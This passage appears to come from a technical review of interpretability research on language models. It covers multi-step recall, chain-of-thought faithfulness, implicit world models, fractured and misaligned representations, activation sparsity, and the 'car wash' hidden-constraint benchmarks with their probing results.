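Lindsey and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can use an intermediate fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is what we would expect if the model identifies the state and then looks up its capital. But the attribution graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which may reflect how often the two cities appear together in text.

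Direct associations like this may account for many correct answers to two-step questions. Pan and colleagues cite work by Sohee Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were removed. The survey also describes another failure, in which late layers support the bridge entity so strongly that the model outputs it instead of the final answer. In the example, the model would reply "John Lennon" when asked for his spouse.

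### Whether the steps happen in order

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that a network generally resolves the steps one after another. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps, in Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J 6B. If each step has to wait for the one before it, the first bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. In Llama 3, the order was often the reverse:

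| Steps in the question | Questions where both became readable | Final answer readable before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

The average layers are less striking. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the bridge entity became readable first, as expected, at layer 5.4, and the final answer followed at layer 9.5.

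Reading early layers is also unreliable. If a hidden state contains little information, the model may name a well-known country or city, which is sometimes the answer. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The final answer still appeared first on four-step questions in Llama 3, but under one of the two filters the difference shrank to 0.2 layers. An early answer may also be a guess based on the wording that the network later confirms or replaces.

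Liu and colleagues propose that a model can reach the answer through the separate steps or by recalling it directly from the wording of the whole question. They write the probability of the final answer as a mixture. In simpler notation, for a question with *n* steps, it is

$$P(\text{right answer}) \approx h \, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n + d\,c + \text{other paths}$$

Here the model takes the stepwise path with probability *h*, and step *i* succeeds with probability sᵢ if all the steps before it have succeeded. The model recalls an answer directly with probability *d*, and that answer is right with probability *c*.

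Suppose a model solves problems step by step 60% of the time and gets each step right 70% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it recalls an answer directly and is right 30% of the time. On a two-step question, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3 = 41%, and direct recall supplies 29% of the right answers. With four steps, accuracy falls to 26%, and direct recall supplies 45% of the right answers. If direct recall stays equally accurate as questions get longer, it supplies a growing share of the right answers.

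An intervention partly supports this. The researchers added noise to the question's starting entity, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers lowered the probability of the right answer more at the last few tokens of the question than at the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the last few tokens mattered much less than the starting entity. Llama 3 therefore seems to have relied less on early recall at the end of the question.

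The formula is more a way of organising these results than a measured law. Any probability can be divided among a complete list of paths, so the explanation depends on measuring how much each path contributes. The formula also treats the paths as alternatives, but a transformer can run several in the same forward pass and add their contributions to the same scores.

In the addition example, suppose the approximate route spreads its probability evenly over 88 to 97, and the last-digit route does the same over 5, 15, 25, ..., 95. Averaging the two distributions gives 95 a probability of only 10%. But scores are logarithms of probabilities (apart from a constant), so adding the scores multiplies the probabilities. After rescaling, 95 has a probability of 100%, because it is the only number that both routes allow. If stepwise and direct recall combine like this, two weak signals for the right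 answer may be enough to produce it, and a strong misleading association may override a correct chain of steps.

Biran and colleagues say back-patching works because it gives the second step more layers to work with, while Liu and colleagues say it strengthens early recall of the answer. The repair rates fit both explanations, so they don't settle the dispute. Replacing the bridge entity, as in the Texas experiment, is a better test, because the answer should change to match only if the model reaches it through that entity.

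### Parallel routes during a chain of thought

A model that writes out its steps can read the bridge entity from its own text, but it may still reach the answer in other ways. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama 2 7B processed puzzles about invented creatures, which it couldn't solve from stored facts. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright.

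As the model wrote its solution, several attention heads in the second half of the network supplied the same answer token simultaneously. They took it from different places, including the worked examples in the prompt, the question itself and the steps the model had already written. The contribution of the written steps varied across the solution. Because other heads may take over when one is switched off, Dutta and colleagues looked for all the routes to the answer together, without switching any off.

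If a model can get the answer directly from the question, an error in its written steps may not change that answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on three small open models. They took a correct solution, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Gemma 2 9B, this led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The less accurate the model normally was on a test, the more often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

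Changing a number had little effect on GSM8K but led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, so the kind of alteration doesn't explain the difference.

These results fit the idea of parallel routes, but they concern only the text the model wrote. On an easy problem, the model may have recalculated the altered step from the question, which isn't a shortcut. The harder tests probably also included more problems the model had barely solved, and almost any disturbance might have made it fail those.

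Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict whether the model would follow an altered step. The probes predicted this fairly well, but shifting the hidden states in the direction the probes had found mostly failed to change the model's behaviour.

A model's reliance on heuristics may also change during a single solution. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) gave four models problems with irrelevant facts. In one, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. Finding how many Judy has requires the totals for Peggy and Walter, but not for Judy's mother. A model that chooses its next step by matching words may calculate the mother's total anyway, because "Judy" appears in both "Judy's mother" and the question.

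In longer, five-step problems, the researchers supplied the correct steps up to a certain point and recorded the model's next step. They counted how often it chose an irrelevant fact that resembled the question, or that came first in the problem, over the fact it needed. When the answer was still several steps away, the models typically chose the irrelevant fact more than half the time. They chose it less often as the answer got closer, and this drop was clearest in GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

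Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead and use heuristics when the goal is further away. But a single method that searches a few steps ahead would also do better near the end, where it has fewer connections to follow, so the models may not be switching between two strategies. The test measures efficiency more than accuracy, because a model can work out an irrelevant fact and still reach the right answer. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers looked only at their outputs.

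### From small models and chosen prompts to current systems

The findings on addition are the most likely to apply to other models. Researchers using different methods found range and last-digit components in Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Nikankin and colleagues got similar results in all four of their models, including one with 70 billion parameters. But they identified the circuit using problems that the models had solved and whose answers fit in a single token. The circuit may therefore leave out parts that matter mainly when a model makes a mistake, and it doesn't show how models handle longer numbers.

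Attribution graphs of Claude can't show how common each mechanism is. The Texas experiment, for example, shows that the model can use an intermediate fact, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. Computations with a few recognisable steps are probably easier to trace, so the published examples may make the model look simpler than it is.

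The balance between stepwise and direct recall is even less certain. GPT-J and Llama 3 8B responded differently to the same interventions, so neither is a reliable guide to a leading model of late 2026. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the difficulty, since back-patching Llama 3 70B corrected its answers to more than half of the questions it had missed, though that model too had to answer without writing any steps.

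Reasoning models usually write out their steps, which avoids the problem of late recall if those steps include the needed fact. Training for reasoning can also make a model less likely to follow a mistaken step, as Jia and Mu found with a small version of DeepSeek R1. But a model may have learned a relevant constraint and still never use it in its reasoning.

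## Tests for fragmented internal representations

A model that adds numbers by combining several partial methods may treat larger subjects in the same way. It could hold many local rules about a city or a solar system, each correct in some situations, without a single representation that fits them together. Such a model could score as well on ordinary test questions as one with a coherent representation, but their scores should differ when a task changes and the local rules contradict each other or no longer apply.

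### A map of Manhattan inferred from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, but the training data included no map. They trained one model on the shortest routes between points, a second on the shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

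By several measures, the models had learned the map. For new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. The models' top-ranked turn was nearly always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the hidden states more than 90% of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the game, however. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, ignoring the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

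Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be legal after both. *Compression* measures how often a model accepts the same onward routes for such pairs. If the intersections or destinations differ, some onward route is legal after one but not the other, and *distinction* measures how well the model identifies these differences. A model accepts an onward route if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

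They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen direction with the legal direction it ranked lowest. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | True differences found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 1% of steps | Valid routes, detours at 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 66% | 6% |
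| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 64% | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so with detours at 1% of steps, about a third of routes would include at least one detour. About a third of the shortest-route model's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

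The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real streets. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors therefore don't explain the model's map.

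But the model with this strange map was the one that handled detours well. It still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half the steps were detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The shortest-route models failed, but they had little or no practice at continuing from a bad turn, which is a simpler explanation than an incoherent map. Their low distinction scores are also partly expected, because a model trained only on shortest routes should give legal but longer routes a low probability. Compression is a fairer test for them, since the best way onward doesn't depend on how the driver arrived.

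Varied training data helped in the board game Othello, as it did with CLIP. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both measures and kept making legal moves after forced detours. A model trained on championship games did badly on all three, although the two models had scored about equally on the usual tests.

Language models were inconsistent on seating puzzles with three people. The sets of clues "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" allow the same single arrangement, so any further clue should fit both sets or neither. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The most consistent of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so 53% of the time. All eight date from 2024 or earlier.

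### Planetary orbits and the wrong law of force

A model's representation should also affect what it learns next. If it represents two inputs as the same situation, a few new examples should lead it to the same conclusion about both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called an *inductive bias probe*, which examines what a model concludes from new examples rather than reading its hidden states, as an ordinary probe does.

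In the Othello version, the researchers gave board positions random labels of 0 or 1, with the same label for every sequence of moves that led to the same board. They trained the model further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other sequences, then repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Let φ(x) be the true board after sequence *x*, and m(x) the model's prediction. Before rescaling, the two scores are

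$$R = P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R is high when the model makes the same prediction for the same board, and D is high when its predictions for different boards vary. Both are needed because a model that always predicts 1 would get a perfect R.

For planets, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of their variation. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had also described orbits accurately, but Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies to many other problems:

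$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had learned something equivalent to Newton's mechanics, a little further training should have enabled it to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law implied by its predictions. The search produced a different incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the implied force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

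The test could have been unfair, because the force depends on a planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from the orbit of a light planet. The researchers therefore included two correct force values from each test system in the further training, so that the model had to infer how force changes with distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. For that model, the formula was m₁/eʳ, which decreases with distance but is still wrong. Comparison models that received the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law, but this shows only that the task is possible with that information. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 network that recovered the law from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

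The results are good evidence that the model learned to predict orbits accurately without learning a readily usable law of gravity, but weaker evidence that it contained several different laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when predictions follow no simple rule, so the five formulas may partly describe noise.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain the failure, which it describes as gravitational forces failing to emerge in the model's internal representations. The orbit experiment didn't establish this directly, because the hidden states might have contained information about forces that the model didn't learn to use during further training.

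The Othello results could also mean that the models have a coarse representation, which groups together boards with the same legal moves but isn't necessarily fragmented. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. In the main test, models also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves. Their training rewarded them for predicting the next move, which doesn't require distinguishing between such boards.

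### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiments on routes and orbits infer a representation from behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the internals of two networks with the same behaviour. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces a picture. Plotting one neuron's activity at every position produces another picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

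The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that had produced those favourites to make the next 15. This is an *open-ended search* because it has no fixed target. One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the skull by *gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The second network had the same structure but started from random weights, and its skull looks identical to the first.

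In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and some later neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the other network, the neurons form irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time to see how each network's picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. They chose their published examples to show each network at its best, but they released all the others too. They got similar results when they changed many weights together in random directions, so the difference doesn't depend on looking at individual weights.

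A *fractured entangled representation* is a disorganised internal representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with other features. The hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large models. This could make it harder for a model to apply what it has learned where training examples are sparse.

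One proposed explanation is that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of Picbreeder's skull image were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry. In earlier experiments, evolutionary search with a Picbreeder image as its fixed target produced larger networks than the originals, which suggests that the evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference between Picbreeder's networks and gradient-trained ones. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models. This produced a skull network that was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its parts didn't separate neatly into features such as an opening mouth.

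Tiny networks that each draw one image are weak evidence about large models, though. Training did not reward the gradient-trained network for storing symmetry only once, because the network had just one picture to reproduce. A language model has to handle a great many related cases, which may favour reusable mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy setting and that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they leave that experiment for future work.

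In reply to this objection, they compare the picture to everything a language model can do, not to one of its answers, because the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. They also describe models that apply a skill in one context but not in another. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

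These examples fit the hypothesis, but they also have simpler explanations. Pictures of ape hands are probably rarer in training data, so the model might fail to draw one with an extra thumb even if it has a single mechanism for adding thumbs. GPT-4 no longer made the counting error, and Kumar and colleagues say this could mean either that its representation had become unified or that its fragments covered more cases. If both success and failure fit the hypothesis, researchers can't test it by looking at behaviour alone.

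A better test would check whether a model uses the same components to count pencils and to count chickens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large model, shows some evidence of such reuse, since it used the same addition feature in ordinary sums and in predicting a journal's publication year.

### A concept that both halves of a model recognise

A model may also contain two representations of a concept without a working connection between them. Many vision-language models join a trained image network to a trained language model through an *adapter*, which converts the image network's output into a form the language model can use.

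In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this connection extends to new concepts. They trained joined models on images and text, leaving out every example they could find of certain concepts, such as zebras. The image network had already learned to classify zebras, and the larger language model still recognised the withheld concepts in text after the joint training.

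| Joined model | Recognition with concepts withheld | Recognition with full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small, choosing among 1,000 descriptions | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small, writing a caption | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, writing a description | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The model sometimes described part of what a picture showed. For example, it called a zebra a "black and white striped giraffe". More complex adapters barely helped the small captioning models, which recognised at most 2.2% of the withheld concepts.

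To explain the failure, Gideoni and colleagues consider a linear adapter. Let v be the image network's vector for a concept and w the language model's vector for the same concept. If the image vectors satisfy

$$v_{\text{zebra}} = v_{\text{horse}} + v_{\text{stripes}},$$

then a linear adapter that correctly converts horses and stripes will give a zebra the vector w_horse + w_stripes. This is correct only if the language model's vectors have the same relationship. An exact linear conversion for a whole set of concepts exists only if every such relationship among the image vectors also holds among the language vectors.

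In these tests, images and text often had different relationships. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (a similarity of 0.97), but the images had a similarity of −0.06. On analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for image models. However, some of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to represent in a few photographs. The theorem concerns exact relationships, and real ones are approximate, so these measurements make a good general conversion less likely but don't rule it out.

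The withheld-concept experiment is stronger evidence than the analogies because it removes paired examples, whose absence is the suspected cause, and the predicted failure follows. But the models may also have failed because they learned to describe pictures using only the kinds of words in their training captions. Showing that the language model still recognised a zebra in text doesn't rule this out.

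The larger model's 21.5% could mean that scale helps or that the filter missed some examples. At first, the researchers filtered out "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the about 20 examples that remained made the model recognise toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved accuracy on the withheld concepts. If so few examples can make a difference, missed examples are likely to matter most for rare concepts.

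Gideoni and colleagues suggest that mismatches between image and language representations also cause many other visual failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. Across 37 models with different image networks, those with better-matched representations tended to do better on four tests of such failures. The match had almost no correlation with performance on two tests of visual reasoning. These results fit their explanation, but they haven't shown that improving the match in a given model reduces its errors.

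### Concentrated activity on harder inputs

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how evenly a model spreads its activity across the last hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. For a hidden state with *d* numbers h₁ to h_d, let T be the set containing the 10% with the largest absolute values. The *Top-10% Energy* is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\in T} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

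If a state has ten equal numbers, S is 10%. If one number is 3 and the other nine are 1, S is 9/18, or 50%. A higher S means activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions, which the researchers call a *sparser* representation.

Harder inputs tended to give sparser states. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity in Qwen2.5-7B was above 0.89. Sparsity also rose when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, when a text given to the model contradicted its stored knowledge, and when the background text was lengthened from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

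The relationship is much weaker for individual problems. On DeepMath-103K, which rates difficulty more finely, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty explained about 2% and 7% of the variation. In an earlier layer of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative. The high MATH-500 figure was probably calculated from averages for each difficulty level, which remove most of the noise.

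Sparsity also depends on more than difficulty, since an odd prompt can raise it a lot even when the question stays the same. The researchers asked a small model the colour of the inside of a mango after different opening texts. The top 5% of dimensions carried 57% of the energy when the opening was a related sentence about bananas, and 76% when it was only the word "Promotion".

To find out how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented network of facts. Rules combined some facts into others, much as "mother" and "employer" combine into "mother's employer". They tested each model on facts from training and on two sets of new facts that followed from the rules. Only the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, showed a consistent pattern. After 2,500 training steps, its results were:

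| Test facts | Accuracy | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 45.67% |
| New, easier | 63% | 45.86% |
| New, harder | 38% | 46.22% |

The difference in energy between the familiar and hardest facts is only about half a point. Sparsity changed far more during training. The top 5% of dimensions carried about 27.5% of the energy at the start, nearly 32% after 1,300 steps and 27.8% after 5,000. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first picks out a few useful features and later spreads familiar information across more dimensions, and that unfamiliar inputs stay sparser because this second stage is incomplete for them. They prove that sparsity can rise and fall in a similar way in a simplified model of training, under certain conditions.

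However, the toy experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. The harder new facts followed from shorter rules, and questions about them often had several valid answers. The slightly sparser states on these questions may therefore reflect uncertainty among those answers.

For each problem, the researchers also used sparsity to choose worked examples of similar difficulty. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy to 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

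The measure is so noisy that a sparse state on one question barely helps predict whether the model will get it wrong. Nor does it show what caused an error, since sparsity might impair the answer or simply accompany the model's uncertainty. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to make a hidden state more or less sparse while keeping the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

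## The car wash question, from behaviour to hidden states

A person wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin put this question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. A Hacker News discussion of the post drew 943 comments. AI sceptics took the answers as confirmation that the models weren't so intelligent after all, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*.

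The short distance in the car wash question suggests walking, but the purpose of the trip implies an unstated constraint that the car must be at the car wash. A model that recommends walking might lack this information, have it but fail to retrieve it, or use it but still give more weight to the distance. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations with repeated trials, altered questions, probes and activation patching.

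### Early tests and prompts

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose "walk". Over ten further attempts, only five models were right every time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but the question is harder for people than it looks.

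Some correct answers came with reasons unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar model first answered "drive", with the argument that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later attempts, its output repeated this argument but the answer was "walk" every time.

The weakness extends beyond car washes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes five questions of this kind, such as whether to walk or sail to the dock where a boat needs repairs. Eight models averaged 40% on them, making this one of the two hardest of the benchmark's 20 categories.

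Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for prompts that would help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got the bare question wrong in all 20 attempts. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced six right answers out of 20. Instructions to write out the situation, task, action and result produced 17. The model had described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash in all 17 of those, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

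A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the same instructions to the newer Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. When the instructions were part of a long prompt from a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. The order of answer and reasoning probably matters, though the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways.

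None of these tests included a question for which walking was the right answer, so a prompt that made a model always recommend driving would have scored 100%.

### How distance and the need for the car combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, compared trips that need the car with trips that don't. They tested seven open models, adding the word "Final:" after each prompt and reading the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score at distance *d* is the log-odds of walking:

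$$s(d) = \log \frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The score uses the natural logarithm, so each additional unit, called a *nat*, multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7.

They varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking makes sense when the coffee shop is near, but distance should be irrelevant for the car wash because the car has to be there. A model that treated the car as a requirement should therefore favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

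No model had a flat curve. The log-odds of walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash curve was just lower:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(d) \approx s_{\text{ctrl}}(d) + \delta$$

Here s_conf is the score for the car wash, where the distance and the constraint conflict, s_ctrl is the score for the coffee shop (the control), and δ is the average difference between them. It ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 nats. The table uses this formula to predict some of the models' scores for a car wash 10 metres away:

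| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Average shift δ | Predicted score for car wash at 10 m | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | −10.1 | +16.6 | +12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | −4.9 | +8.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | −2.9 | +5.5 | +4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | −2.0 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. A shift of −2.5 lowers this to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. The model therefore gives the right answer without treating the car as a requirement, because its initial preference for walking was weak. Qwen3-4B's shift is four times as large, but it still recommends walking because its initial preference for walking is much stronger.

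The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 nats at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9, so the two curves get closer at longer distances and the car wash curve is somewhat flatter. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because even perfectly correlated curves can have different slopes.

It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the need for the car. Unlike the coffee prompts, the car wash prompts mention a car, and that word alone may make "drive" more probable. A better control would be a trip to the car wash that doesn't require the car, such as one to buy a gift card.

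The scores also come from answers the models gave immediately. In Wunderlich's test, which required models to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten attempts. The two tests also used different wording and distances, so the cause of the discrepancy isn't known, but the sweep alone would make this model look better at the car wash question than it is.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for a petrol station and for a tyre shop, where the user has a flat tyre. The tyre example is doubtful because they count "drive" as the right answer, but elsewhere in the paper they use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an infeasible action.

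An additive shift can still lead to correct answers. In another sweep, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but the shift was large enough that five of six models chose the suitable business at every price.

### Minimal pairs and selectivity

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 everyday questions. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint. They averaged 61.5% when the constraint required an object to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop being closed or not offering the service.

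HOB also has versions of the questions without the constraint, but many of them differ from the originals in other ways too. In one pair, the original is about washing a car before a road trip and the rewrite is about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues later checked 100 of these pairs, and only four met their standard for a *minimal pair*, in which a small edit changes one fact and reverses the right answer.

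They therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the action people prefer, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. Five people rated each version of every candidate scenario, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

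Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the option the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option after the edit has removed the constraint. The model's *selectivity* is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfectly selective model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always recommends walking (0 − 0). Each of ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026:

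| Model | p_A (constraint present) | p_R (constraint removed) | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
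| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied, but when the question was edited to remove the constraint, it still chose the option the constraint would have required 18% of the time. It would have ranked first on a test containing only questions with constraints, but it ranks fourth on selectivity.

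Wrongly walking is a more serious error than wrongly driving, although selectivity gives the two equal weight. Someone who walks to the car wash to have the car washed has wasted the trip, while someone who drives there for a gift card still gets the card.

Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, but the margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all include the human score. The human score is also too high, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios. A scenario qualified only if four of five raters agreed on both versions, which guarantees a human selectivity of at least 0.6. The best of these models were therefore about as selective as people, and newer models have since replaced several of them.

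Models still often missed constraints of the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. On a question about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose to drive 46% of the time. The car wash scenario isn't in CORE-100, because it failed the human validation even after a rewrite.

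### Whether the hidden states contain the constraint

These results describe how answers change, but they don't show what happens inside the models. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to tell questions with a constraint from questions without one. The best probe was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B, at layer 27, and 88.0% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, at layer 20.

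They conclude that hidden-constraint failures are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". On this account, the model computes that the car must be at the car wash, but that information doesn't reach the part of the computation that chooses the answer. Something similar may have happened in the small models that miscounted letters even though probes could recover the right count.

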